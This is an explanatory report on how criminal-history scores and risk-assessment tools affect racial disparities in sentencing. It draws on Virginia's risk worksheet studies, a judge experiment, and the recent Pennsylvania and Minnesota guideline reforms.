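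According to the National Academies, some researchers between the 1930s and the 1970s took harsher outcomes for Black defendants as evidence of discrimination without accounting for prior record. A judge who sentenced everyone by the same rule could have produced those results if prior records differed by race. From the 1970s, researchers began adjusting for criminal history and the severity of the offence. These factors explained much of the variation in sentences, but some racial difference usually remained. According to a Crime and Justice Research Alliance profile of the criminologist Ojmarrh Mitchell, his analysis of 71 studies found that courts generally sentenced African Americans more harshly than White people for similar offences.

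Adjusting for prior record is useful for answering one question but can mislead on another. Suppose a court convicts 100 Black men and 100 White men of identical burglaries, and sentences those with long records to 36 months and the rest to 12. If 60 of the Black men and 40 of the White men have long records, the average sentence is 26.4 months for the Black men and 21.6 months for the White men.

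The 4.8-month gap disappears when only men with similar records are compared. That result is correct for testing whether the judge treated Black and White men with the same record alike. But if the extra 20 Black men have long records only because police were more likely to catch them for the same conduct, then race did affect punishment, by 4.8 months on average, and adjusting for record hides that effect. If they have long records because they offended more, leaving out the adjustment would wrongly attribute the effect of their conduct to bias.

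The adjustment also hides the effect of policy. If the commission in this example cut the added time for a long record from 24 months to 12, the racial gap would fall by half, to 2.4 months. A study that held prior record constant would find no disparity before or after the change. Mitchell, Yan and Oramas Mora (2023), in *Trends in Prison Sentences and Racial Disparities*, object to the usual method because it removes lawmakers' discretionary choices from the analysis. Even someone who considers prior record a legitimate reason for a longer sentence has to decide how much time it should add.

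Researchers can report the racial gap in punishment both with and without adjusting for prior record. The difference shows how much of the gap is due to differences in prior record. To decide whether that part is justified, they would need outside evidence about how people got their records, and that evidence is better for robbery than for drug offenses.

Data on how judges apply a sentencing grid would also miss racial gaps that arise before sentencing. In Maryland, 80% of Black defendants and 71% of White defendants spent some time locked up, a gap of 9 percentage points. For time after sentencing alone, the gap was 3.5 points (55.5% and 52.0%), so a large part of the difference came from detention before sentencing.

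### Florida: longer records, fewer prison sentences

Florida's sentencing statute, *The Criminal Punishment Code*, states that sentencing is neutral with respect to race. Mitchell and colleagues studied 20 years of felony cases under the Code to see how prison sentences and racial disparities changed as defendants' prior records grew longer.

Criminal history scores rose sharply over the period. If courts had continued to give those scores the same weight, more defendants would have gone to prison. Instead, the use of prison and the racial disparities in it fell markedly. The researchers used decomposition models to separate changes in the kinds of defendants before the courts from changes in how courts treated similar defendants. They found that criminal history influenced decisions less than before, and that judges more often went below the recommended sentence. If courts had followed the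 rules more closely, racial disparities in prison sentences would have grown.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose courts imprison 60% of defendants with long records and 20% of the rest. At first, 40% of Black defendants and 25% of White defendants have long records, so 36% of Black defendants and 30% of White defendants go to prison, a gap of 6 percentage points. Long records then become more common, rising to 50% of Black defendants and 30% of White defendants. If courts sentence as before, the gap in imprisonment grows to 8 points (40% and 32%). But if they start imprisoning only 40% of defendants with long records, it shrinks to 4 points (30% and 26%), even though the gap in records has widened.

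Florida's prison data also suggest that the racial gap in imprisonment narrowed because of changes in practice rather than law. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Justice System Disparities* (2024) reports that Florida imprisoned Black people at 8 times the White rate in 2000 and 4.6 times in 2019. Changes in admissions explained most of the drop, while changes to sentencing statutes appeared to have no effect.

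Leniency can't fully explain the fall in disparity, though. Disparity fell most for drug offences, where the imprisonment rate fell by 60% for Black adults but rose by 75% for White adults. Changes in drug use or policing may have contributed to both trends. A smaller racial gap also isn't necessarily good for everyone, since part of this one came from imprisoning more White people.

### Harcourt's forecast

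Guideline data support the link Harcourt drew between reliance on prior record and racial imbalance in prisons. In all four states the Robina Institute compared, Black defendants had higher criminal history scores, and those scores moved a larger share of them into the prison range. In the Florida study, disparities fell when courts gave criminal history less weight.

The size and certainty of the predicted effect are harder to defend. Most of the disparity in the Robina states already existed at conviction. Florida's disparities shrank even though records grew longer and the Code stayed in force, so a formal rule that counts prior record doesn't determine how courts use it. States with guidelines also don't stand out for racial disparity. In 2005, ten of the seventeen guideline states in the institute's ranking were in the half with lower Black-to-White imprisonment ratios. This is weak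 evidence that guidelines are harmless, because judges in other states also consider prior record.

A guideline score also has a different purpose from a risk score, which affects the comparison. A Florida Senate bill analysis says the Code's primary purpose is to punish the offender, so its points need not match anyone's chance of rearrest. A commission that wanted to predict rearrest might give old convictions fewer points than a guideline grid does, particularly for older defendants. In Minnesota in 2012, over half of the people sent to prison were in the prison range only because of their records, and more than a third of this group were 40 or older. A risk score that took account of age would probably rate many of them lower than the grid does.

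That might reduce the racial gap or increase it. Counting age would also raise the scores of young defendants, and Black defendants may be younger on average, as they were in Jabri's sample. To find out which effect is larger, a commission would have to calculate both scores for the same defendants and compare the resulting sentence recommendations.

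## Studies of judges: what happens when courts are given risk scores

Guideline data show how courts sentence when prior record officially counts, but Harcourt predicted that disparity would grow once officials adopted risk tools. Whether it does depends on how judges sentenced before they had the scores and how they use them.

Suppose a tool rates 50% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants high risk, and judges jail exactly those people. If judges used to jail 55% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants, the tool narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to 10. The same scores would widen the gap from 5 points to 10 if judges used to jail 45% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants.

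Giving judges risk scores could plausibly reduce or increase racial disparity in sentencing. Judges without a score still guess at risk, and some may assume that Black defendants are more likely to reoffend. A score based on facts about the individual could replace that assumption. In research on hiring, employers who couldn't see applicants' criminal records hired fewer Black applicants, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. But if judges had been treating Black and white defendants alike, a score that runs higher for Black defendants would increase the disparity.

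### Virginia before and after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave its judges risk scores. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to identify which ones. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. The score, described in the first section, covers drug, larceny and fraud cases and excludes people with violent convictions.

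A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet. If the total falls below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. This usually means probation, but someone facing prison may get a shorter jail term instead. Judges can ignore the recommendation.

The original worksheet counted earlier convictions and imprisonment, recent arrests, sex, age, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added only 9. Among defendants who faced prison and had the same guideline recommendation, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to score below the cut-off. Earlier imprisonment contributed most to the racial gap in scores, followed by employment, sex and marital status. Virginia is a good test of Harcourt's forecast because the state used a score with a racial gap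 to choose people for leniency.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendation by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of the people the worksheet recommended for one. They also gave one to 16% of the people with higher scores.

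Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences in the two years before and after the change, using defendants who weren't eligible for a score to account for other trends. Overall, the tool changed neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher, although the state intended the score only to identify people for leniency.

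Virginia's risk instrument for sexual offences can only raise the recommended sentencing range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges politically when they gave a lighter sentence, much as Harcourt expected risk tools to protect officials who release prisoners.

Stevenson and Doleac found no good evidence that moving jail time from low scorers to high scorers reduced reoffending, although it should have. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version of their paper, they estimate that the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, which is consistent with no change.

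One reason may be that the score predicts poorly. Its AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the federal PCRA. A machine-learning model that also used race and many more facts about each person's record reached only 0.59. Stevenson and Doleac think prediction is hard here because the eligible defendants are so similar. Another reason is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people, whom the worksheet rates as risky.

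### The racial gap before and after

Estimating the tool's effect on racial disparity requires one more comparison. Suppose the gap between Black and White defendants' average sentences grows from 2 months to 3 among people eligible for a score, and from 4 months to 4.5 among everyone else. The gap grew by 1 month in the first group and half a month in the second, so the estimated effect of the tool is to widen the gap by half a month.

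In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparity. When sentences longer than seven years are counted as seven, their best estimate is that the tool lengthened Black defendants' sentences by 0.6 months relative to White defendants' sentences. The margin of error runs from a decrease of 0.2 months to an increase of 1.4 months. The upper end would be an increase of about 13%, because Black defendants who would have been eligible for the tool averaged 10.6 months before it was adopted. The appendix's alternative tests give slightly negative estimates for the chance of going to jail or prison, all consistent with zero.

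These results don't support Harcourt's claim that disparity would "unquestionably" worsen, but they can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. They may also understate the score's effect on people who received one, because court staff filled in the worksheet for only about 70% of defendants who seemed eligible. The judges already had guidelines that counted prior record, so the study measures the effect of adding a risk score to that system, not the effect of using prior record in the first place.

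The tool disadvantaged young people. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be in jail or prison, and their sentences grew by about 12%.

Racial disparity did increase in some courts. In the 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac identified the judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off. Among the more responsive half, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to White defendants', and their sentences grew by about 17%. This is the best evidence for Harcourt's argument in the Virginia data, since disparity grew where judges seemed to rely most on the score.

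The evidence is still weak. The 4-point increase isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, though the increase in sentence length is. If these judges handled about half of the cases, a 4-point increase in their courts and no change statewide would also imply a decrease of about 4 points in the other courts. The judges there paid little attention to the score and had no obvious reason to change, so chance or some other difference between the courts may explain part of the result. Stevenson and Doleac call the finding a red flag and hesitate to generalise from it.

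### Different sentences for the same score

Racial disparity can also come from how judges respond to a score. In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same score, after adjusting for age, sex, employment and marriage. The difference fell to 15% among people with the same guideline recommendation, and to 12% after Stevenson and Doleac allowed for differences between judges. Adding their own prediction of reoffending, which used race, barely changed it. Judges were therefore not just responding to a higher risk of reconviction that the worksheet had missed, at least as far as that prediction could measure it.

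A second Virginia study, by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, covers more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's press release about the study, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges more often rejected a recommended alternative punishment when the defendant was Black. Among similar defendants, Black defendants received alternatives 6% less often, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper found no significant racial difference among defendants recommended for alternatives, but it did find one among high scorers, where judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants jail or prison.

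Ho also concludes that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending. Among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with 26% when the judge locked them up anyway. But judges may have locked up the people who seemed most likely to reoffend, for reasons the worksheet didn't capture. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cut-off largely avoids this problem, and it suggests the opposite. People just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

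If judges depart from the score in ways that hurt Black defendants, one possible remedy is to make them follow it. Stevenson and Doleac simulated several versions of strict compliance. In every version, people who scored below the cut-off and faced only jail served no time. The versions differed in what happened to everyone else. The last two columns show the estimated effect on sentence length.

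| Low scorers facing prison | People above the cut-off | All eligible defendants | Black defendants relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | Actual sentence | −40% | +18% |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −12% | +5% |
| No time | Average for their score and guideline recommendation | −51% | +6% |
| 12 months in jail | Average for their score and guideline recommendation | −20% | −7% |

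Only the 18% increase in the racial gap is too large for chance to readily explain, but the pattern makes sense. Giving low scorers no jail time widens the relative gap because more of them are White. Giving the same sentence to everyone with the same score and recommendation narrows the gap because judges had been giving Black defendants longer sentences.

The conclusion drawn from the first row also depends on the choice of measure. Given the racial make-up of the eligible group, the row implies that sentences would fall by roughly 36% for Black defendants and 46% for White defendants. Black defendants would spend much less time behind bars, but the racial imbalance that concerns Harcourt would grow.

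If judges had strictly followed the risk scores, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 8 to 16 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the 4 points that Stevenson and Doleac observed. Judges who saw youth as a reason for mercy reduced the score's effect on young defendants.

### How far judges rely on the scores

Monahan, Metz and Garrett surveyed Virginia's judges for *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*. A strong majority agreed that sentences for defendants eligible for a score should take account of their risk of reoffending. But only half said they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent risk assessment, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. In Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, one judge who paid little attention to the worksheets said, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges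 weren't fully aware that they had a score to use, and judges received almost no training on the subject.

A survey can't measure how much the scores changed sentences, but court data also suggest that many judges lost interest in the scores. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and after that Stevenson and Doleac usually could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low scorers who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Garrett and Monahan report a slightly higher share for 2016, 42%.

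Virginia revised the worksheet in 2013 and removed employment and marital status, two of the main contributors to the racial gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in sentencing disparities afterwards. This result is hard to interpret because the score's influence had declined so much by then that removing almost any input might have had no visible effect.

Some judges had practical reasons for not following a recommendation. A strong majority of judges in the survey said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, and Garrett and Monahan found that judges used alternatives more where mental health and addiction services were available. How often judges follow the guidelines still varies by place. In fiscal year 2025, they did so in 63% of cases around Arlington and 90% around Radford, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission.

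Uneven use of risk scores across courts can create racial disparity even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Suppose one court hears 80 White and 20 Black defendants with low scores, while another hears 20 White and 80 Black defendants with low scores. Both courts used to keep 30% of these defendants out of jail, regardless of race. The first court starts following the score and now keeps 60% out of jail, but the second has no treatment programme and stays at 30%. Across the two courts, 54% of the White defendants and 36% of the Black defendants now avoid jail, compared with 30% of each group before.

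Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, though with pretrial release rather than sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that racial disparity there grew after judges received risk scores, largely because some areas used the scores more than others.

### An experiment with a hypothetical defendant

Virginia introduced its score everywhere at once, so researchers had to compare people who also differed in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that changes only the facts they are studying. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a fictional man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, chosen at random. The man was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school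 or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included or omitted risk assessment information.

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the results as the chance that a judge would choose jail or prison instead of probation.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
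| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man when they had no risk information, but harsher towards him when they had it, although the information was the same for both men. Skeem and her colleagues think that judges saw poverty as a partial excuse when they were thinking about blame, but as a warning sign when the file made them think about future crime. If so, a score could increase disparity even when it doesn't differ between groups. Studies of the scores alone, such as validation studies and recomputed models, would miss this effect.

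The result needs replicating before anyone relies on its size. The researchers had tentatively expected that risk information would not change the difference in how judges treated the two men. If about 85 judges read each version, chance could easily move the 30-point swing by 20 points in either direction. The researchers also chose a case that gave judges unusual freedom and involved a defendant of moderate to high risk. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

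The experiment varied wealth, not race, so it can't show that judges would reinterpret a Black defendant's score in the same way. The Virginia data don't clearly show the effect even for poverty. Unemployed defendants there received sentences about 7% shorter than employed defendants with the same score and recommendation, which suggests that judges given a score still treated hardship as a reason for leniency. But unemployment adds points to the score, so unemployed defendants must have fewer points from other factors than employed defendants with the same score, and that could also explain the shorter sentences.

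### How often anyone has made the comparison

Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and another six where at least one county uses or permits it. In 2019 they described their study as the first to measure how introducing such a tool changes sentencing outcomes. Ho's study, as Tulane University describes it, examines how judges respond to recommendations from a tool already in use. It can show unequal treatment under the tool, but not whether treatment was more equal before the tool was introduced.

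Broader claims that these tools cause harm often rest on evidence from other parts of the justice system. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) warns that tools built on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial disparities. Its real-world examples come from predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago, not from sentencing, where a judge may disregard the prediction.

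Pennsylvania's courts began using a risk score in July 2020, so the state could provide another before-and-after comparison. But interviews suggest that judges there consistently ignore the score. If they do, finding no change in disparity would reveal little about what happens when judges follow one.

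## Proposals and reforms that make prior record count for less

Judges can ignore a risk score, but a sentencing grid builds prior record into every recommended sentence. A sentencing commission can change how much prior record counts, and Pennsylvania, Washington State and Minnesota have reduced its weight since 2023. If relying on prior record increases racial inequality in prisons, as Harcourt argues, these reforms should reduce it.

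### Risk and blame

The preventive reason for counting prior record is that people with records are more likely to offend again. A longer sentence keeps them from offending outside prison for a time, and the threat of one may deter them. Richard Frase and Julian Roberts, whose book *Paying for the Past* is the main critique of the practice, accept that a record predicts new crime. But according to Ghandnoosh and colleagues, Frase and Roberts object that most criminal history scores leave out facts that predict reoffending, such as age, and include others that add little to the prediction. They also doubt that longer sentences deter many people, since offenders often don't expect to get caught or don't know the penalty.

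The retributive argument for counting prior record is that someone who offends again after a conviction has failed to change course and deserves more punishment. Rhys Hester and colleagues reply that a person with many convictions may be more blameworthy overall but has already served the sentences for those crimes. They argue that adding years for them conflicts with the values behind the double jeopardy rule, which bars the state from punishing someone twice for one offence. This objection is strong when a record doubles or triples a sentence, but weaker when it adds only a small amount for committing the new crime despite an earlier warning. Hester and colleagues accept that blame can justify a little extra punishment.

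The two reasons may not both apply to the same convictions. Ten convictions for shoplifting are a good sign that an eleventh will follow, but they hardly make a person more to blame for an assault. A commission has to ask whether an item predicts reoffending, bears on blame, or both to know what it would lose by dropping that item from the score. Few commissions have asked this. The law professor Michael Tonry, who worked with seven commissions, recalls that their policies came from "back-of-an-envelope calculations and collective intuitive judgements".

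### What the critics would change

Frase wanted sentencing commissions to consider whether to use criminal history at all, as well as how to calculate the score. Kelly Lyn Mitchell, who chairs Minnesota's commission and at the time also worked at the Robina Institute, recalled this in a 2022 speech to the National Association of Sentencing Commissions. The American proposals are milder than the practice in Scandinavia, where, according to Tonry, courts mostly don't use criminal history.

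Tonry would cap the share of a sentence that comes from prior record at one-third, so that a record could multiply a sentence by at most 1.5. The record of the Maryland robber in the section on sentencing data raised the midpoint of his recommended range from 5.5 years to 11.5. Under Tonry's cap, the midpoint could rise to at most 8.25 years. Ghandnoosh and colleagues propose a cap of 10% for sentences of ten years or more, which would limit the multiplier to 1.11. They argue that people who serve such long terms are less likely to reoffend.

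A commission that adopted both caps would have to phase in the stricter one, or a longer record could lead to a shorter sentence. Suppose an offence alone deserves seven years. A fairly long record could raise the sentence to 9.9 years under Tonry's cap. A slightly longer record would push it past ten years, where the 10% cap applies, and the sentence would drop to 7.8 years.

Another proposal is to stop counting old convictions. Many states already do this after a set period, most commonly ten years, but Ghandnoosh and colleagues would count only convictions from the last seven years. They cite research in which people with a record who had gone about seven years without an arrest were hardly more likely to be arrested than people with no record. That research supports ignoring old convictions in hiring more directly than at sentencing, where the person has just been convicted again.

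Ghandnoosh and colleagues would also exclude offences committed before the age of 18 and many drug convictions. Young people's brains are still developing, which weakens the case for blaming them years later. A past drug conviction may do little to predict theft, and drug records depend the most on where police look.

### Testing Pennsylvania's score

Pennsylvania's criminal history score, the Prior Record Score, had eight categories under the guidelines that took effect in 2012. Six were numbered 0 to 5, and the other two were for repeat serious offenders. Each earlier offence added one to four points depending on its seriousness, except for minor misdemeanours, which added points in groups. A person could therefore reach category 4 through a string of petty crimes, two drug felonies or a single rape.

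The score predicted reoffending poorly. In a three-year follow-up of 130,758 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, some categories did not separate people by likelihood of rearrest. Several rules that raised people's scores often improved the AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks people by risk, by only one percentage point.

The state's commission then asked a team at Carnegie Mellon University to examine the score. *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania* (Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues, 2022) used records of 785,952 people sentenced between 2001 and 2019, and counted someone as reoffending if a new crime within three years led to a conviction. The reoffending rate was 18.8% overall and 15% in category 0, which implies about 23% for everyone with a higher score. But the rate levelled off from category 2 onwards and fell in the highest category. Someone in category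 5 faced a much longer recommended sentence than someone in category 2 but was no more likely to reoffend.

*Assessment of Prior Record Score Informs Pennsylvania Commission's Comprehensive Review*, a memo by Carnegie Mellon University and the commission, suggests that age explains the plateau. People with long records tend to be older, and older people reoffend less. If so, a longer record might still signal more risk among people of the same age, but the score did not predict reconviction among defendants aged 18 to 24.

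The plateau weakens the argument that the upper categories prevent crime. A commission could still justify them on grounds of blame, but it would then have to explain why several minor convictions make someone as blameworthy as one rape does.

Black defendants had higher scores than White defendants despite being younger on average. In the sample, 57% of White defendants and 41% of Black defendants were in category 0. Black defendants were also more likely to be locked up than White defendants in the same category, and in categories 0 to 3 their average sentence was almost twice as long. More serious offences could explain some of that difference, but disparities remained when Chen and colleagues compared people whose offences were also similar in seriousness, especially among those with short records and less serious offences. Changing how the score counts old convictions would do little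 to reduce that part of the gap.

### Pennsylvania's eighth edition

The commission adopted the eighth edition of its guidelines in 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. Chen and colleagues had tested a draft that sorted prior records into four categories (none, low, medium and high), based mainly on the severity of past offences and much less on their number. Reconviction rates rose clearly from none to low to medium but fell in the high category. Among Black defendants, the rate didn't rise meaningfully between low and medium. Chen and colleagues mention age and differences in the likelihood of arrest as possible reasons.

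The criminologist C. Clare Strange told The Conversation that the final version also has more than twice as many categories of offence severity as before, and broader rules for letting old convictions lapse. Strange expects the finer categories to leave less room for disparity, because similar crimes will get more specific and consistent recommendations. Pennsylvania's judges must consider the guidelines but don't have to follow them.

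*Rewriting the Record* (2026) follows Pennsylvania's reform through ten years of reports and transcripts from over 50 hours of meetings and hearings. It treats the state as a notable exception, since commissions have generally shown no interest in changing policies that they know contribute to disparity. Even in Pennsylvania, the process from the first proposals to the adopted score was long and at times difficult. According to Strange, some people wanted tougher sentences and didn't see reducing disparity as the main goal.

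The reform's effect on racial disparity is hard to predict. Category 0 held 53% of cases under the old score but 44% under the draft, because a single misdemeanour no longer counts as a clean record. Some people with trivial records could therefore get a higher score than before. Counting the severity of earlier convictions instead of their number could also widen the racial gap. In Maryland, the gap between Black and White defendants was much wider for serious earlier convictions than for having any adult record. If Pennsylvania's defendants are similar, the racial effect will depend on how much the new grid reduces the penalty for a serious record.

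Strange is leading a five-year evaluation of sentences by race and ethnicity under the new guidelines. Around 2029, it should show whether disparities fell and, if they didn't, why.

### Minnesota's first attempt

Minnesota's average criminal history score rose from 1.6 in 2001–2005 to 2.2 in 2015–2019, and Black defendants had the highest scores throughout. Mitchell, the commission's chair, thinks a 2006 change in the law may explain part of the increase. It made a third or fourth offence of certain kinds, such as assault or drink-driving, a felony, which adds more to a later score than a misdemeanour does. Scores jumped again around 2016, and she could find no policy that explained it. The cause may have been better record-keeping after the commission introduced an electronic worksheet.

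After the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, Minnesota's sentencing commission began to review its guidelines for racial effects. It looked first at "custody status", which added between half a point and two points if a person offended while on probation, on supervised release or in custody. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota panel weighs lighter sentences for some offenders*, removing these points would have freed 536 prison beds, and Republican lawmakers called the proposal "soft on crime". The Center of the American Experiment, a conservative think tank, organised a campaign that produced more than 3,800 comments, according to its article *They listened! Sentencing Commission postpones vote*. The commission postponed its vote.

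### The 2026 reform

The commission later proposed a broader package, drawing on an evaluation of the score by Julia Laskorunsky of the Robina Institute. According to the summary of her results in the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2026 Report to the Legislature* (2026), people with custody points were only slightly more likely to reoffend, and the points identified just 1 in 100 of those who did. Juvenile adjudications (a juvenile court's findings that a young person committed an offence) did not significantly predict reoffending.

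In November 2025, Laskorunsky, the economist Aaron Sojourner and two colleagues endorsed the package. In *Testimony to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission*, Reitz, Uggen and colleagues (2025) wrote that custody points increased the number of people recommended for prison and contributed to racial disparity but barely improved prediction. They also argued that, for otherwise similar people, prison generally does no more than community sanctions to reduce reoffending.

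The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission adopted the package by ten votes to one on 18 December 2025, according to its *Approved Meeting Minutes* (2025). Frase, by then a member, voted for it. The changes apply to offences committed from 1 August 2026.

| Part of the record | Before | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old felonies | Lapse after 15 years | Lapse after 10 years |
| Old misdemeanours | Lapse after 10 years | Lapse after 7 years |
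| Juvenile adjudications | Some add points | Don't count |
| Offending while under supervision or in custody | Adds 0.5 to 2 points | Can add months to the sentence, but no points |
| No earlier conviction of any kind | No special rule | A listed reason for a lighter sentence |

Suppose a man commits an unarmed robbery while on probation for a felony, and his earlier felonies are worth two points. Under the old rules, his custody status would have raised his score to 3, and the grid would have recommended 33 months in prison. Now his score stays at 2, and the grid recommends probation. He serves a prison term of 28 months, plus some extra time for his custody status, only if the court later revokes that probation. If one of his earlier felonies is too old to count, his score is lower still.

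The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's treatment of custody status is a compromise between risk and blame. Custody status no longer decides who goes to prison, because it predicts so little. But it still lengthens the sentence, because the commission thinks that offending under supervision makes a person more blameworthy. The commission's *2026 Amendments* (2026) now list both risk and blame as reasons for the score, and add that the score is "not meant to impose cumulative penalties" for offences that courts have already punished.

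The commission left the largest component, earlier felonies, mostly intact. Laskorunsky (2024) had presented options such as giving every felony one point regardless of its seriousness and merging categories with similar rates of reoffending, but the package included neither.

### Fewer Black prisoners, but a larger share

The commission's staff projected how the package would eventually change the prison population, assuming that the people it affects will resemble those in recent cases.

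| Group | Prisoners per 100,000 adults, 2023 | Projected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 104 | 93 | −10.6% |
| Black | 950 | 866 | −8.9% |
| American Indian | 1,100 | 961 | −12.7% |
| Hispanic | 174 | 151 | −13.0% |
| Asian | 88 | 78 | −11.8% |

Relative to population, the reform would keep nearly eight times as many Black people as White people out of prison. But the Black share of Minnesota's prisoners would rise slightly, from 37.1% to 37.7%, because every other group's imprisonment rate would fall by a larger percentage. Harcourt measures inequality by this share, so on his measure, making prior record count for less would make the state's prisons slightly more unequal.

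This projection reflects more than the changes to criminal history, because the package also raised the severity rankings of several assaults and the staff assumed that the legislature would change some maximum sentences. An earlier estimate from Mitchell's speech isolates the effect of completely removing custody status. The Black imprisonment rate would have fallen from 1,202 to 1,167 per 100,000 adults and the White rate from 115 to 109. The difference between the rates would have shrunk from 1,087 to 1,058, but the ratio would have risen from 10.5 to 10.7.

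Harcourt's argument may still hold for the score as a whole, since the Robina Institute found that longer records moved proportionally more Black than White defendants into Minnesota's prison range. The effect depends on which parts of the score a commission removes. Lapse rules mainly help people old enough to have old convictions, and if Black defendants in Minnesota are younger on average, as they were in Pennsylvania, they will benefit less. Geography may also matter, because the court district that covers Minneapolis supplied 25% of the state's prisoners but would account for only 17% of the beds saved. A commission that wanted to reduce the Black share of prisoners would need to calculate each component's effect separately and might have to cut the weight of recent felonies.

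Any effect will also be gradual, because the new rules don't shorten existing sentences. The staff expected the package to save about 200 beds in its first fiscal year and 834 by 2054.

### Washington and the federal guidelines

Washington passed a law in 2023 that keeps most juvenile adjudications out of adult criminal history scores. Ghandnoosh and colleagues say that this law, like the reforms in Pennsylvania and Minnesota, does not help people already serving sentences, and they want courts to be able to resentence those people.

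In November 2023, the U.S. Sentencing Commission cut the criminal history points added for offending while under a criminal sentence from two to one, and to none for people with six or fewer points from the rest of their record. Groups including the Juvenile Law Center and The Sentencing Project have also urged the Commission to reconsider its use of juvenile records. Its 2024 amendments gave judges more scope to treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

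### The cost to public safety

Opponents of Minnesota's first proposal said that shorter sentences for repeat offenders would endanger the public. The reply that custody status and juvenile records barely predict reoffending is a good answer to the claim that points for them identify dangerous people. But it doesn't show that releasing those people sooner would lead to no additional crime, because people can't commit crimes outside prison while they are in it, however poorly the score predicted what they would do.

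The commission's staff projected that about 409 people a year would get probation instead of prison, which would save 609 beds. Those people would therefore spend an average of about a year and a half in the community instead of in prison. Some will commit crimes in that time, but the staff did not estimate how many crimes.

The reform is also harder to defend as one that affects only people with petty records, because 58% of the beds saved would have held someone with an earlier offence against a person. Among prisoners not serving life sentences, 42% have such an offence on their record. The higher share is unsurprising because the reform is aimed at people with records, and 62% of the beds saved would have held someone whose current offence was not against a person.

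Minnesota's lapse rule also goes further than the research behind it. The commission cites studies of people who did not reoffend for seven to ten years, but an old felony lapses in Minnesota even if the person has been convicted of something else in the meantime. The commission acknowledges this and says the rule is simple to apply accurately. The risk to public safety is limited because a persistent offender's newer convictions still count.

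### Uniformity and plea bargaining

Grids exist partly to make sentences consistent, and some critics worry that the new rules will make them harder to use. Strange has heard this complaint about Pennsylvania's many offence categories. About 95% of criminal cases end in a plea deal. Prosecutors and defence lawyers now have more categories to argue over, which could make negotiations slower and more complicated. Those negotiations happen out of public view, so a disparity that moved into them would be hard to detect.

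Keeping a harsh grid doesn't guarantee uniform sentences either. In 2024, Minnesota judges did not impose prison in 41% of the cases where the grid recommended it. White defendants were more likely than average to receive this leniency, while American Indian and Hispanic defendants were less likely. If the grid recommends prison for fewer people, fewer will depend on a judge's willingness to make an exception. In Florida, by contrast, judges' departures from the recommendations helped reduce racial disparity, so the effect of limiting discretion depends on how judges have been using it.

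Minnesota's new reason for leniency towards people with no earlier conviction gives judges more discretion, but it may also add racial disparity. If a smaller share of Black than White defendants have no earlier conviction, this leniency will go disproportionately to White defendants, just as longer sentences for repeat offenders fall disproportionately on Black defendants. Limiting the penalty for a long record would avoid this problem.

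### When the record returns as offence severity

A grid that gives less weight to prior record gives relatively more to the current offence. This should reduce the racial gap somewhat, because Black and White defendants differed less on offence severity than on criminal history in the four states the Robina Institute compared. But offence severity also depends on the charge, and prosecutors can often choose between charges for the same conduct.

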